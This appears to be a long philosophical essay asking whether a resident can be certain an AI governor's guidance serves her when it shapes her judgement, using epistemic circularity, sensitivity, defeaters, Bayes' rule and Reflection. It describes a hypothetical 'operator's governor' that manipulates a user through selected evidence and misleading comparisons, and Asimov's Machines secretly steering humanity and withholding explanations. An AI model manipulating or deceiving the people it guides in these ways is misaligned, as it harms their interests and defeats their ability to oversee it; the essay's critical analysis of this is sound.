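# Can a person be certain that an AI governor's guidance serves them, when it shapes the judgement they would check it with?

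## The question and the argument behind it

An AI governor is an AI system whose guidance decides or strongly steers public and personal choices across a population. The idea is still mostly hypothetical, but it raises a question that people already ask about doctors, parents and governments: how can someone tell whether a powerful guide is good for her when it has helped form her opinions? According to one argument with four premises, she can never be certain. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what certainty is, how deeply the governor affects her, and what else she can rely on.

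### The resident's case

Suppose a woman cooked in a city restaurant, shared a flat near her friends and planned to open her own restaurant. Three years ago she began to follow an AI governor's guidance on work, housing and health. It advised her to retrain as a laboratory technician in a smaller town, found her a flat near the laboratory, and gave her a plan of sleep, diet and medication for her high blood pressure. She followed nearly all of this advice. She now keeps regular hours, earns about as much as before and sees her old friends a few times a year. She is no longer interested in opening a restaurant. She says that she is content and that the governor has been good for her.

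Two very different governors could have led her to give that answer. Suppose that a serving governor chose the laboratory because the restaurant would probably have failed and the late hours were damaging her health. Her life is going better than it would have without the guidance. Now suppose that she has an operator's governor, run by a company that needed technicians in that town and owned the block of flats. Her restaurant would have done well, and her life is going worse than it would have without the guidance. But the operator's governor also showed her job listings in which cooks fared badly, compared her every month with people who had ignored its advice and ended up badly off, and left the restaurant out of its plans until she stopped bringing it up. She is content in this version too, and sincerely gives the acquaintance the same answer.

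Guidance here includes advice she can refuse, default choices she would have to opt out of, and decisions made for her, such as which flat she is given. Guidance serves her if it makes her life go better for her, though people disagree about whether "better" means her contentment, the satisfaction of her wishes, or something that neither of these determines. Shaping is any lasting effect the governor has on her evidence, reasoning, skills or preferences. The term implies no criticism, because the governor that serves her also shapes her, if only by sending her to a laboratory where she learns to read a blood test.

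### Four channels of shaping

The governor affects the evidence she sees. It selects the jobs, flats and treatments she hears about, and the people she compares herself with. Because she never opened the restaurant, she has no accounts to check, whichever governor she has. The obvious source for an estimate of how it would have done is the governor's own forecast.

The governor also affects how she reasons about what she sees. If every recommendation lists the health risks first, she may come to put health first in decisions that don't involve the governor. This could be an improvement. A governor could equally teach her to ask how often forecasts of this kind have come true, which would make her a better judge of its advice.

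A person can also lose skills without acquiring any false beliefs. After three years of accepting the flats and wages on offer, she may be out of practice at reading a lease, bargaining with an employer or noticing that a doctor's answer was vague. She might miss a bad clause in a contract that she would once have caught.

Changes in what she wants work differently again, because they alter the standard by which she judges her life. If she no longer wants a restaurant, she can see full and honest figures for the one she might have had and not be troubled. A remedy for one channel can therefore leave the others untouched. A law that forced the governor to publish all its data would improve her evidence, but it would not teach her to read a lease or bring back her old ambition.

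### How near existing systems come

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister with the task of ending corruption in public contracts, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Diella began as a chatbot that the country's National Agency for Information Society made with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. Rama promised that it would manage and award all public tenders, but Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* notes that the government gave no details of human oversight or of the risk that someone might manipulate the system. A year later the agency behind Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con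 IA* (2026). Rama was still defending Diella at the United Nations on 25 September as a way to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Other governments keep people in office and use AI to support them. Britain's AI minister is a politician, Kanishka Narayan, whose appointment ForUA's *В уряді Великобританії з'явився міністр з питань ШІ* (2026) covers, and Bulgaria is preparing a programme to use AI in public administration, according to Fakti.bg's *Minister Vasilev*. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, to an advisory role in sentencing, as Rost (2026) recounts in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. All of these roles are much narrower than a true governor's. Even if Diella awarded every public tender in Albania, it would only be choosing contractors, such as the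 firm that repairs a road, and residents would still find their own jobs, homes and doctors.

### Feeling sure, being certain and knowing

The resident feels sure that the guidance serves her. Philosophers call this psychological certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) separates it from epistemic certainty, which a belief has when it has the highest possible standing in terms of evidence and reasons. Philosophers don't agree on what that standing is. The account that matters most here is infallibility, which says that a person is certain when her grounds leave no possibility of error.

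This can be stated exactly in terms of probability. Let *h* be the claim that the guidance serves her, and let *j* be her grounds for believing it. To be certain of *h*, she needs P(*h* | *j*) = 1, meaning that *h* has a probability of 1 given those grounds. She also needs P(*j*) = 1, because doubtful grounds cannot make anything else certain. Suppose her grounds are that the guidance has improved her life in every way that matters. That would guarantee that it serves her, so P(*h* | *j*) = 1. But she would first have to be certain of the improvement, and for that she has to use her own judgement.

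An absence of contrary evidence does not amount to certainty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who sees something far away that looks like a hawk. His guardian angel at once destroys every other flying object in the area, so nothing nearby remains that he could have mistaken for a hawk, but his evidence is still only a distant glimpse. A resident who never meets anyone the governor has harmed is in a similar position, and in a worse one if such people exist and the governor keeps them out of her sight.

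A person can feel sure without being certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* distinguishes the doubts a person feels from the doubts that would be rational given her evidence, and compares the case to a brutal tyrant who sincerely reports a clear conscience. The tyrant may still have acted badly, just as the resident may sincerely feel sure but have poor evidence. Someone can also have excellent grounds for a belief and still feel uneasy about it.

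Knowledge requires less than certainty. On the usual account, it is a true belief with good enough justification, plus some further condition that philosophers have been trying to specify since the 1960s. A student who worked hard, concentrated in the exam and has done well in similar ones may know before the results come out that she has passed, provided that she has in fact passed. Fallibilism is the view that justification is never conclusive, so some rational doubt is always possible. Most philosophers who hold this view also think that people know a great deal, though without certainty.

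Justified confidence is a weaker standard still. It is a degree of belief that fits the evidence, and a person can have it in a claim that turns out to be false. If the evidence available to the resident makes it 70 per cent likely that the guidance serves her, she is right to be 70 per cent confident that it does, even if she has the operator's governor.

### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

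1. She can be certain that the guidance serves her only through a check that relies on her own judgement.
2. The governor shapes that judgement.
3. A judgement so shaped might approve the guidance whether or not it serves her.
4. A check that might approve either way cannot give certainty.

So she can never be certain that the guidance serves her.

Premise 1 depends on how much a given check relies on her judgement. She could consult a foreign auditor, an old friend or a blood-pressure monitor. She would still have to decide whether the auditor is competent and whether blood pressure is what matters, but reading a number off a screen takes much less judgement than weighing up three years of her life. If a check relies only on a part of her judgement that the governor has not shaped, the argument has a gap.

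Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and it can hold to different degrees. Experiments on how much AI systems change people's opinions provide relevant evidence. The degree also depends on which parts of the resident's judgement the governor affects, since it might change her taste in work but not her arithmetic. Her judgement before the three years began was free of the governor's influence, but she had no evidence then of how things would turn out. Rost argues more broadly that institutional oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate a system independently, which becomes harder as the system's abilities outgrow theirs. The resident could lose her independence even without such a gap in ability, because it would be enough for the governor to supply most of the material she reasons from.

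The strength of premise 3 depends on the word "might". If it means only that a mistaken approval is conceivable, the premise is hard to deny but weak. If it means that there is a serious chance of one, the premise is true only if the shaping favours approval regardless of the quality of the guidance. A governor that trained her to find faults in its advice would make her less likely to approve bad advice. The operator's governor does the reverse, but only because the case describes it that way. An invented case can show that two governors could leave her saying the same thing, but it can't show how often real people would end up like her.

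Premise 4 is close to true by definition if certainty means having grounds that leave no possibility of error, but it is disputable on looser meanings. Some philosophers let the standard vary with context, so a resident could count as certain in a chat with an acquaintance but not in a court of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is genuine certainty. Descartes wrote of moral certainty, which is enough to guide a person's conduct even though the belief could, strictly speaking, be false. That may be all a resident needs when deciding whether to renew her lease.

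Fallibilism alone implies that a person cannot be certain an AI governor's guidance serves her, whether or not it shapes her judgement. Norton argues in *Inductive Fallibilism* that when people's only means of finding out a truth is fallible, they cannot be certain of that truth even if they believe it. By that standard, she could not be certain that her mother's advice served her either. The argument is still worth pursuing because the governor might also take away her knowledge, or even her justified confidence, that its guidance serves her.

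Descartes imagined an evil genius that plants false beliefs in a person's mind while everything still feels normal to them. That possibility casts doubt on every belief anyone holds, but nobody has any particular reason to think the evil genius exists. The resident's governor does exist, it affects what she sees and wants every day, and a company may be making money from the result. These facts give her a more specific reason for doubt than Descartes had, and something she can investigate.

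### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov imagined this situation in 1950 in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, where vast computers called Machines manage the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about a series of small failures: World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output has fallen at the Almaden mercury mines. The Machines are not supposed to make mistakes, so he suspects that members of a movement called the Society for Humanity are ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines allow for disobedience, and that they caused the failures themselves to ease their opponents out of influential jobs. They must protect humanity from harm, and they calculate that losing the Machines would harm it most.

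Byerley objects that Calvin does not really know this. She replies that people can only guess. When Byerley put the problem to a Machine, it answered that "the matter admits of no explanation", which Calvin takes to mean that an explanation would do harm. She says the Machines may be leading humanity towards a simple farming life or a rigid caste society, and had better not announce it, because people think what they are used to is good and so would resist the change.

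Calvin's remark about habit is a reason to doubt her own trust in the Machines. People who had lived in a caste society for long enough would be used to that too, and would call it good whether the Machines had chosen well or badly. Calvin takes reassurance from the First Law, a rule against harming human beings that robots in these stories cannot break. The resident has no such reassurance, because whether her governor follows a rule of that kind is part of what she is trying to find out.

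Earlier in the story Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, explains why nobody can deceive a Machine with false data. The Machine rejects any item that conflicts with the rest of its data, and he points out that people have no other way to detect a wrong item either. He admits one exception, a body of data that is consistent but subtly wrong throughout, which he thinks is almost impossible for people to construct. Constructing one would be much easier for a governor that supplied most of what the resident sees.

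## Checking a source by means of itself

If a governor's data were consistent but slanted throughout, nobody could find the slant by comparing its parts. The resident has the same difficulty on a smaller scale whenever she relies on what the governor has told her in deciding whether to trust it. Philosophers call an argument epistemically circular when it defends a source's reliability with premises from that source. William Alston, the philosopher who named these arguments, concluded that some of them work, even though they look worthless.

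### The track-record argument

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations people normally meet. The simplest method is to examine its record. Someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. An investigator checks, sees the goldfinch and marks the belief as true. She does the same for a large and well-chosen sample of beliefs. If 97 per cent are true, she concludes that sense perception is reliable.

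But the investigator had to look to check on the goldfinch. A camera would not help, because someone has to look at the photograph, or at any instrument that reads it. Even an ecology advanced enough to infer the goldfinch's presence from general laws would rest on observations. Alston found the same circle in arguments from practical success. People who trust their senses make good predictions and usually agree with one another, but they have to look to learn that a prediction came true and listen to learn that other people agree. He called a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises from that source. Memory, introspection and reasoning are probably basic too.

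An argument is logically circular when its conclusion is also one of its premises, as in "the guidance serves her, therefore the guidance serves her". The track-record argument is not circular in this way, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, and the claim that sense perception is reliable appears only as the conclusion. But the investigator assumes that claim in practice when she trusts her senses to collect the premises, even if she has never put it into words.

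Alston thought that the argument could therefore still justify its conclusion. For it to do so, the investigator must have justification for the premises, the premises must support the conclusion, and the inference must add support that the conclusion would otherwise lack. Alston denied that she needs justification for trusting her senses before she can accept the premises, as the circularity seems to require. In his view, a person who believes there is a tree in front of her because it looks that way is justified if she has no overriding reason to think otherwise. So she can use justified beliefs about things like trees to reach a justified belief that her senses are reliable. He added that a stricter rule would never let anyone start. If seeing a tree justified the belief only when combined with a justified belief that sight is reliable, that combination should need the backing of a further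 belief, and so on without end.

He also held that the argument cannot persuade a person who truly doubts her senses, because she will reject its premises. Nor can it give her what he called full reflective justification, which would require an argument for every premise she uses, and for every premise of those arguments in turn. Nobody can have that for any belief. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, point out a more practical worry in his later work. People ask whether a source is reliable because they want to tell good sources from bad ones, and circular arguments do not help them do this. Alston's own example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, is gazing into a crystal ball. If crystal balls were reliable, a believer could use one to compile a record showing that they were.

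Suppose the resident lists forty pieces of the governor's advice, judges that thirty-eight turned out well, and concludes that its guidance serves her. Her argument is circular only to the extent that the governor supplied her judgement of the results. If she counts the laboratory job as a success because she remembers the job listings in which cooks fared badly, the governor gave her that premise. But if her reason is that she no longer comes home at two in the morning, she found that out for herself, although the governor may have taught her how much weight to give it.

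### Sources that vouch for themselves

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest, since a liar would also say yes. Reid was arguing that nobody can use reasoning to prove that reasoning is trustworthy, but his example applies even more directly to the resident. If she asks her governor whether it serves her, she can expect it to say yes whether or not it does.

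A puzzle about an imaginary island shows more exactly how much such an answer can tell us. Each islander is a knight, who always answers correctly, a knave, who always answers incorrectly, or a fool, who answers at random. A visitor named Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" and hears "Yes". Every knight would say this, as would every knave, because for a knave it is the wrong answer, and half of the fools. If Raymond began by thinking the three kinds equally likely, he should now put the chance of a knight at 40 per cent, a knave at 40 per cent and a fool at 20 per cent. The islander is now less likely to be a fool, but their next answer is still as likely to be wrong as right. On an island without knaves, the same "Yes" would have raised the chance of a knight from a half to two thirds.

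A source's word about itself can count as evidence when the only danger is incompetence. If the resident worried only that the governor might be incompetent, a clear and coherent account of how it serves her would be mildly reassuring. The same account would not help her rule out the operator's governor, which would lie about whether it serves her even if it gave correct answers about train times and blood tests.

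Jonathan Vogel's case of Roxanne and her fuel gauge involves a slower kind of self-checking. Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She notes that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, and counts this as a success. She repeats this on many days without ever checking the tank another way, then concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. The gauge is in fact reliable, but in Titelbaum's telling of the story in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she starts with no justification for thinking that it is or that it isn't.

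Roxanne's method is flawed because it could not have revealed an error. She checked each reading only against itself, so a gauge stuck at "full" would have had the same perfect record. Raymond's question could at least have been answered "No". Roxanne's case is also more unusual than it looks, because ordinary drivers check their gauges all the time without meaning to. As Bondy notes in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, the needle sinks as they drive and rises when they fill the tank.

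The resident could repeat Roxanne's mistake with the monthly comparisons. Each month the operator's governor reports that she is better off than people who ignored its advice. She believes the report, concludes from it that she is better off, and counts the comparison as correct. After three years she has counted thirty-six correct comparisons out of thirty-six. Even if every comparison were accurate, her count would give her no reason to think so. Bondy explains that the many unreliable sources, such as tea leaves and crystal balls, could all build up the same kind of record in their own favour, so such a record is no reason to believe in any of them. If the resident already had some other reason to trust the comparisons, only that reason would support her trust.

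### Knowledge that comes too easily, or not at all

Stewart Cohen traces Roxanne's success to the absence of a rule that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows the source is reliable. Many theories of knowledge reject this rule and allow what Cohen calls basic knowledge, which can come from a source whose reliability the person has never established. On such a theory, Roxanne can know from the gauge alone that the tank is full, and she can combine many such readings to learn that the gauge is reliable. Cohen objects that this makes knowledge too easy to get. The resident would know from the thirty-six comparisons that they were accurate, provided only that they were in fact accurate.

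To stop this, the rule has to require that a person know a source is reliable *before* she learns anything from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this requirement raises an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion. To know that a source is reliable, she must first know that some of the beliefs it produces are true, but she can't learn that from the source itself until she knows it is reliable. She can turn to another source, but the same requirement applies there, and she will eventually run out of sources. Suppose the resident refuses to believe the governor's figures on restaurant failures until she has verified them. She asks a friend who runs a café, wonders whether the friend exaggerates, falls back on her own memories of the trade, and then has to ask how good her memory is. By this standard she knows nothing about restaurants or anything else.

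Most philosophers would rather accept that knowledge comes too easily than that we have none, so they have to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure. Markie (2005), in *Easy knowledge*, accepts basic knowledge and says the fault in her argument is that it would never persuade anyone who doubted the gauge. That fits Reid's case well but Roxanne's less well, because nobody in her story doubts the gauge and she isn't trying to persuade anyone.

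Another option is to apply the strict rule only to outside sources. People may trust their own eyes, memory and reasoning without checking them first, since they have nothing else to begin with, but they need some reason to trust a gauge, a stranger or a governor. On this view Roxanne and Raymond are at fault, but scepticism about everything does not follow. It also seems to follow that the resident should ask for evidence before believing the monthly comparisons, but may rely on her own judgement until she has cause to doubt it.

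The governor has already influenced the judgement the resident would check it with. When she thinks of a cook's life as precarious, she is using her own judgement rather than taking anyone's word for it, yet the thought may come from three years of job listings that the operator's governor selected. If she remembered where it came from, she could treat it as the governor's testimony and ask for evidence. But people often forget the source of a belief and keep the belief. Unlike Roxanne, who can always tell the gauge from her own eyes, the resident may have no way to tell which of her opinions began as guidance.

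### Would she believe it anyway?

Premise 4 is that a check cannot give certainty if it might approve the guidance whether or not the guidance serves the person. One theory of knowledge supports a stronger claim, that such a check may not even give knowledge. On this theory, a person knows something only if her belief is sensitive, meaning that she would not hold it if it were false. Salerno, in *Truth-tracking and the Problem of Reflective Knowledge*, traces the earliest version to Fred Dretske and counts Robert Nozick and Keith DeRose among its defenders. Sensitivity explains why it is useless to ask a man whether he is honest, since anyone who took his word for it would believe him honest even if he weren't.

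To apply the test to the resident, we have to imagine that the guidance does not serve her while changing as little else as possible. The result depends on how the guidance fails. Alvin Goldman raised a similar question about eyesight. If a person's eyes went wrong at random, she would see many contradictions and stop trusting them, but if they went wrong systematically, she might never notice. Similarly, if the resident's governor began to fail at random, sending her to flats that did not exist and prescribing pills that raised her blood pressure, she would soon stop believing that it served her. But if the most likely failure is the slanted guidance of the operator's governor, she would go on believing it, because the case describes her as content in both versions, and so her belief is insensitive to that failure.

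The test also gives different results for different beliefs. Her belief that her blood pressure has come down is sensitive, because a monitor would show if it were still high. Her belief that she is better off than she would have been with the restaurant has no such support, because she would never have seen the restaurant's accounts.

Vogel pointed out a serious weakness in the sensitivity condition. It rules out much of what people ordinarily know by induction, that is, by expecting what has happened before to happen again. When the resident was a cook, she might have left butter beside a hot oven, gone home, and known an hour later that it had melted. If it had somehow stayed solid, she would still have believed that it had melted. Her belief was therefore insensitive, but it would be odd to deny that she knew. The condition also conflicts with the idea that people can know the plain logical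 consequences of what they know. Under it, the resident could know from the monitor that her blood pressure is normal, yet not know that the monitor isn't showing a normal reading for high blood pressure, because if it were, she would be fooled.

So an insensitive belief may still be knowledge, and the resident cannot conclude that she lacks knowledge merely because the operator's governor would have left her equally content. The cook knew from long experience of butter and ovens that the exception was very rare. The resident would need similar grounds for thinking that governors like hers seldom mislead people, and those grounds could not all come from the governor. Even then she could not be certain, because the cook's own grounds left some possibility of error about the butter.

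### When a doubt is a reason

Alston's defence of circular arguments applied only to a person with no overriding reason to distrust the belief in question. Such a reason is one kind of defeater, which is something that removes a belief's justification. On the view Cohen describes in *Bootstrapping*, a person who sees a table that looks red may believe that it is red without first checking her colour vision, but she loses her justification if she gets reason to think that her colour vision is unreliable. Some philosophers who hold that justification comes from reliable processes include an exception for defeaters in their definition of justification, as *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* does.

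Michael Bergmann shows that circular support cannot restore lost justification. Suppose the person with doubtful colour vision looks at a hundred more objects, forms beliefs about their colours and concludes that her vision is excellent. She has already lost her justification for beliefs of that sort, so the new ones cannot restore it. For the same reason, if the resident has good grounds to doubt the monthly comparisons, a thirty-seventh comparison will not remove the doubt, and neither will an audit that the governor carries out on itself. If she doubts her own sense of what makes a good life, she cannot settle the doubt by consulting that sense again and finding that she is still content.

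Knowing that one's judgement has been shaped does not seem to be a defeater by itself. A medical student knows that her teachers have changed how she looks at an X-ray, and this gives her more reason to trust what she sees. A defeater requires some reason to think that the influence made the person's judgement worse, or at least that it would have produced the same judgement whether or not that judgement was true. The resident has no such reason if all she knows is that the governor affected her taste in work. She has a weak reason if she learns that its operator earns money when she stays in the laboratory, and a strong one if she also learns that the operator owns her flat and that the governor dropped the restaurant from her plans while she still wanted it.

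However, a person can have a defeater without believing that anything is wrong. On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she need only have considered whether a source is reliable and suspended judgement. By that standard, a resident who reflects on the two governors and can't tell which she has may lose a justification that her less reflective neighbour keeps. This is hard to accept in full, because if raising the question were enough, anyone could destroy a person's knowledge by telling her a story about evil geniuses. It is more plausible that suspending judgement defeats a belief only when the person's evidence makes it reasonable to suspend. It may well be reasonable for a resident who knows how much the governor controls and nothing about who runs it, but probably not for one who knows that it has an honest operator and a good public record.

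A defeater also undermines only some of her beliefs. Evidence that the governor slanted the job listings undermines her belief that cooks fare badly, but not her arithmetic or her belief that she sleeps better than she used to. Since the governor controls much of her evidence, it can keep defeaters from reaching her. She would then still be justified, in the sense that her belief fits the evidence she has, but only because she has not seen the rest.

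### The objection from general scepticism

A critic may reply that this has little to do with AI governors, because parents, teachers and employers also shape everyone's judgement, and nobody can examine her judgement without using it. Alston's result about full reflective justification seems to support the critic, since it covers every belief. If the resident is only in the same position as everyone else, the governor has not made her worse off.

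Descartes tried to escape that general condition, and his attempt shows how hard that is. To rule out an evil genius, he tried to prove that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true, by arguing that a perfect God exists and would not deceive him. But he had to rely on clear and distinct perception to follow his own proof, as his contemporaries Marin Mersenne and Antoine Arnauld objected. Philosophers call this the Cartesian circle. Descartes answered that he needed God only to vouch for proofs he remembered, because he could not doubt a proof while he was attending to it. Even if that answer works, it does little for the resident. She cannot hold three years of her life in mind at once like a short proof, so her verdict on them depends on memory, which Descartes himself thought needed a guarantee.

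On a more modest reading, Descartes was testing whether careful reasoning would lead him to conclude that reasoning is untrustworthy. It did not, which is of some interest. The resident can try something similar by looking for contradictions in the guidance. If the governor recommended her flat because the street was quiet, and a year later praised it for being lively, she has good reason to doubt the guidance. If she finds no contradictions, she has some evidence against incompetence, but hardly any against being misled by an operator who took care to be consistent.

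The critic is right about certainty, which fallibilism rules out with or without a governor. But the comparison with Descartes fails for knowledge and justified confidence, because the resident's doubt, unlike his, has specific grounds and so can become a defeater.

She also has better means of answering it than Descartes had. He held that even an evil genius could not make him wrong about his own existence while he was thinking, but nearly all his other beliefs, including those about arithmetic, were open to doubt. The governor's influence is partial. It may have changed her view of restaurants but left her able to add up a column of figures or notice that a room is damp. Its influence also began at a particular time, so if she kept the notebook in which she once planned her menus and costs, she can read what she thought before then. Finally, some people and records are outside its influence.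 For example, she could find out from a land registry who owns her block of flats.

But she might not always have these advantages. A child who grew up under the governor would have no earlier notebook to consult. Since an AI governor guides a whole population, the resident's old friends may have been following its advice for as long as she has, and the clerks at the land registry may come to depend on it for their records. The more of her judgement it shapes, and the more people it guides, the closer she comes to the position Descartes imagined.

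### Could trust in a governor be a hinge?

Ludwig Wittgenstein answered the sceptic differently in the notes published as *On Certainty*. He wrote that whenever people investigate something, they leave certain propositions out of doubt, and he compared these to the hinges on which a door turns. A historian who doubted that the earth existed a century ago could not investigate anything that happened then. Wittgenstein thought that people neither know nor justify their hinges, because they can do either only once the hinges are in place. He suggested that one of these hinges is the reliability of our basic sources of belief.

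Crispin Wright developed this into a theory of entitlement, on which a person may take some things for granted without evidence, including the reliability of her senses, because she could not inquire into anything otherwise. This blocks the problem of the criterion, since she no longer has to justify her trust in her senses before using them. Duncan Pritchard objects that Wright has shown only that the trust is practical. It may be sensible to assume that one's senses are reliable if one could not inquire without doing so, but that doesn't show that they are reliable.

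Trust in a governor could perhaps become a hinge in the same way. Alston once defended relying on our basic sources by arguing that they are firmly rooted in our lives, psychologically and socially, and that we could replace them only with extreme difficulty, if at all. He later gave up this defence. After two or three generations, a governor might be similarly rooted and hard to replace. If nobody remembered how to choose a doctor or find a home without guidance, doubting the guidance could feel as idle as doubting one's eyes.

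How hard a source is to replace is a poor test, though, because a governor could pass it by making people dependent. The test would give an operator who wanted to escape scrutiny a reason to let residents' skills decay until they could not manage without the system. Wright's test is stricter, since it covers only what a person must take for granted to inquire at all, and trust in the governor fails it. The resident found work and homes for years before she followed any guidance. She can doubt the guidance today and still read a lease, if slowly, or telephone a friend, neither of which she could do if she gave up all trust in her senses and memory.

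Her own judgement has a much better claim to be a hinge. She cannot doubt all of it at once, because she would have nothing left to doubt it with, and if Wright is correct, she needs no evidence before she uses it. But the entitlement covers her judgement in general, not each opinion she holds. She can ask where her loss of interest in the restaurant came from while still trusting her memory, arithmetic and eyes.

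## How much influenced approval proves

According to premise 3, a resident whose judgement has been shaped might approve the guidance whether or not it serves her. Her approval is strong evidence that it serves her if she would probably have noticed bad guidance, but very weak evidence if she would have approved of almost anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives figures for these cases and those in between.

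### Approval as evidence

Let *S* be the claim that the guidance serves her, and let *a* be the fact that she approves of it. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

P(*S* | *a*) / P(not-*S* | *a*) = P(*S*) / P(not-*S*) × P(*a* | *S*) / P(*a* | not-*S*)

The left-hand side is the odds that the guidance serves her after she takes her approval into account. These equal her starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable her approval is if the guidance serves her than if it doesn't. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of three quarters.

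Suppose she starts from even odds that the guidance serves her, and the governor has not affected how she judges it. To use invented figures for a fairly good judge, she would approve 90 per cent of the time if the guidance served her and 20 per cent if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, so her approval raises the probability that the guidance serves her from 0.5 to about 0.82. If she disapproved, the ratio would be 10/80, and the probability would fall to about 0.11.

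Now suppose that three years of selected listings and monthly comparisons have shaped her towards approval, so that she would approve 95 per cent of the time if served and 90 per cent of the time if not. The ratio is now barely above 1, and her approval leaves the probability at about 0.51. She is as content as before, but her contentment is now very weak evidence that the guidance serves her. Her disapproval would be twice as likely if the guidance did not serve her, so it would lower the probability to about 0.33. In a population shaped like this, a rare complaint therefore deserves more attention than praise does.

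In practice she doesn't know which of these people she is. If she thinks the two equally likely, she should average their approval rates, which gives 92.5 per cent if served and 55 per cent if not. Approval then raises the probability that she is served to about 0.63, and disapproval lowers it to about 0.14. The figure after approval is below the midpoint of 0.82 and 0.51, which is about 0.66, because people who have been shaped towards approval approve more often. Her approval is therefore also evidence that the governor has shaped her in this way, and raises the probability of that from 0.5 to about 0.63.

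Shaping can also make approval more informative. A governor that trained her to find faults in its advice might cut her rate of mistaken approval to 5 per cent, and her approval would then raise the probability to about 0.95. The table gives all four cases, each starting from even odds.

| Her judgement of the guidance | Approves if served | Approves if not served | Probability after approval | Probability after disapproval |
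|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shaped | 90% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Shaped towards approval | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Equally likely to be either of these | 92.5% | 55% | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Trained to find faults | 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The formula also confirms premise 4, that a check cannot give certainty if it could end in approval whether or not the guidance serves her. If she has any chance of approving guidance that doesn't serve her, the likelihood ratio is finite, and a finite ratio cannot raise even odds to a probability of 1.

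### Estimating the rates

To use this calculation, the resident would need real rates. She knows that she approves, but she can't observe how often she would approve if the guidance were failing her, because she has lived only one of the two lives. She has to estimate that rate using the judgement that the governor may have shaped.

If the governor has shaped her towards approval and she believes it hasn't, she can do the arithmetic correctly and still get 0.82 when the right answer is 0.51. An operator who wanted this result could get it just by persuading her that she is hard to fool. Allowing for some doubt helps only if she allows for enough. If she puts the chance of having been shaped at 10 per cent when she should put it at 50, she gets 0.77 instead of 0.63.

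A survey finding that 90 per cent of the other residents approve would not settle the question for her. On the rates above, she should expect that result whether the governor serves everyone and has shaped nobody towards approval, or serves nobody and has shaped them all.

Her own past offers somewhat better evidence. If the governor once recommended a flat and she turned it down because the bedroom was damp, she has rejected bad advice at least once. That suggests she approves bad advice about flats well under 90 per cent of the time, though it is little evidence of how she would judge a change of career.

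### Deferring to a later self

Three years ago, when she was still a cook, she had to decide whether to accept the governor's guidance. Suppose the governor had told her, truthfully, that nearly everyone who follows its guidance for three years comes to believe that the guidance serves them. She might have reasoned that she would come to believe this too, and would know more by then, so she might as well believe it now.

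A principle called Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, seems to support her. It can be written as:

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

Here Cr₀ is a person's current credence (her degree of confidence), and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time. Under the formula, on the supposition that she will later believe *A* to degree *r*, she should believe it to degree *r* now. She should treat her later self as an expert. Her credence today will then equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks tomorrow's test is equally likely to leave her 80 per cent or 40 per cent confident that her blood pressure is under control, she should be 60 per cent confident today.

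This is sensible when a person expects only to learn. It also means she can't expect learning to make her more confident on average, because if she could see that coming, she should already be more confident. The cook might be 50 per cent confident that the guidance would serve her, and predict that in three years she will be 90 per cent confident whatever happens. She can then either raise her confidence now or conclude that something other than evidence will change her mind.

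Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument. Suppose the cook thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of becoming 90 per cent confident that the guidance serves her, but that even if she does, the chance that it serves her will be only 50 per cent. Today a bookmaker pays her £50 for a ticket that will pay him £100 if the guidance serves her, and they agree to cancel the sale unless she becomes 90 per cent confident. He also bets her £20 at even odds that she will not become that confident. If she does, he sells the ticket back to her for £90, which she now considers fair, so he makes £40 on the ticket and loses £20 on the other bet. If she does not, the ticket sale is cancelled and he wins £20. He ends up £20 ahead either way, although she thought every bet was fair when she made it. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and philosophers often take it as a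 sign that the loser's beliefs are inconsistent.

Even so, in some cases it is a mistake to follow Reflection. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, someone who is sure that she will take it tomorrow should be 99 per cent confident today that she will be able to fly. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) collects six kinds of counterexample, several of which involve no drugs or future irrationality. In one, a woman eating spaghetti for dinner expects that she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. She should not conclude now, while she can see the spaghetti, that she is probably eating something else. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that he would lose his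 judgement when he heard the sirens.

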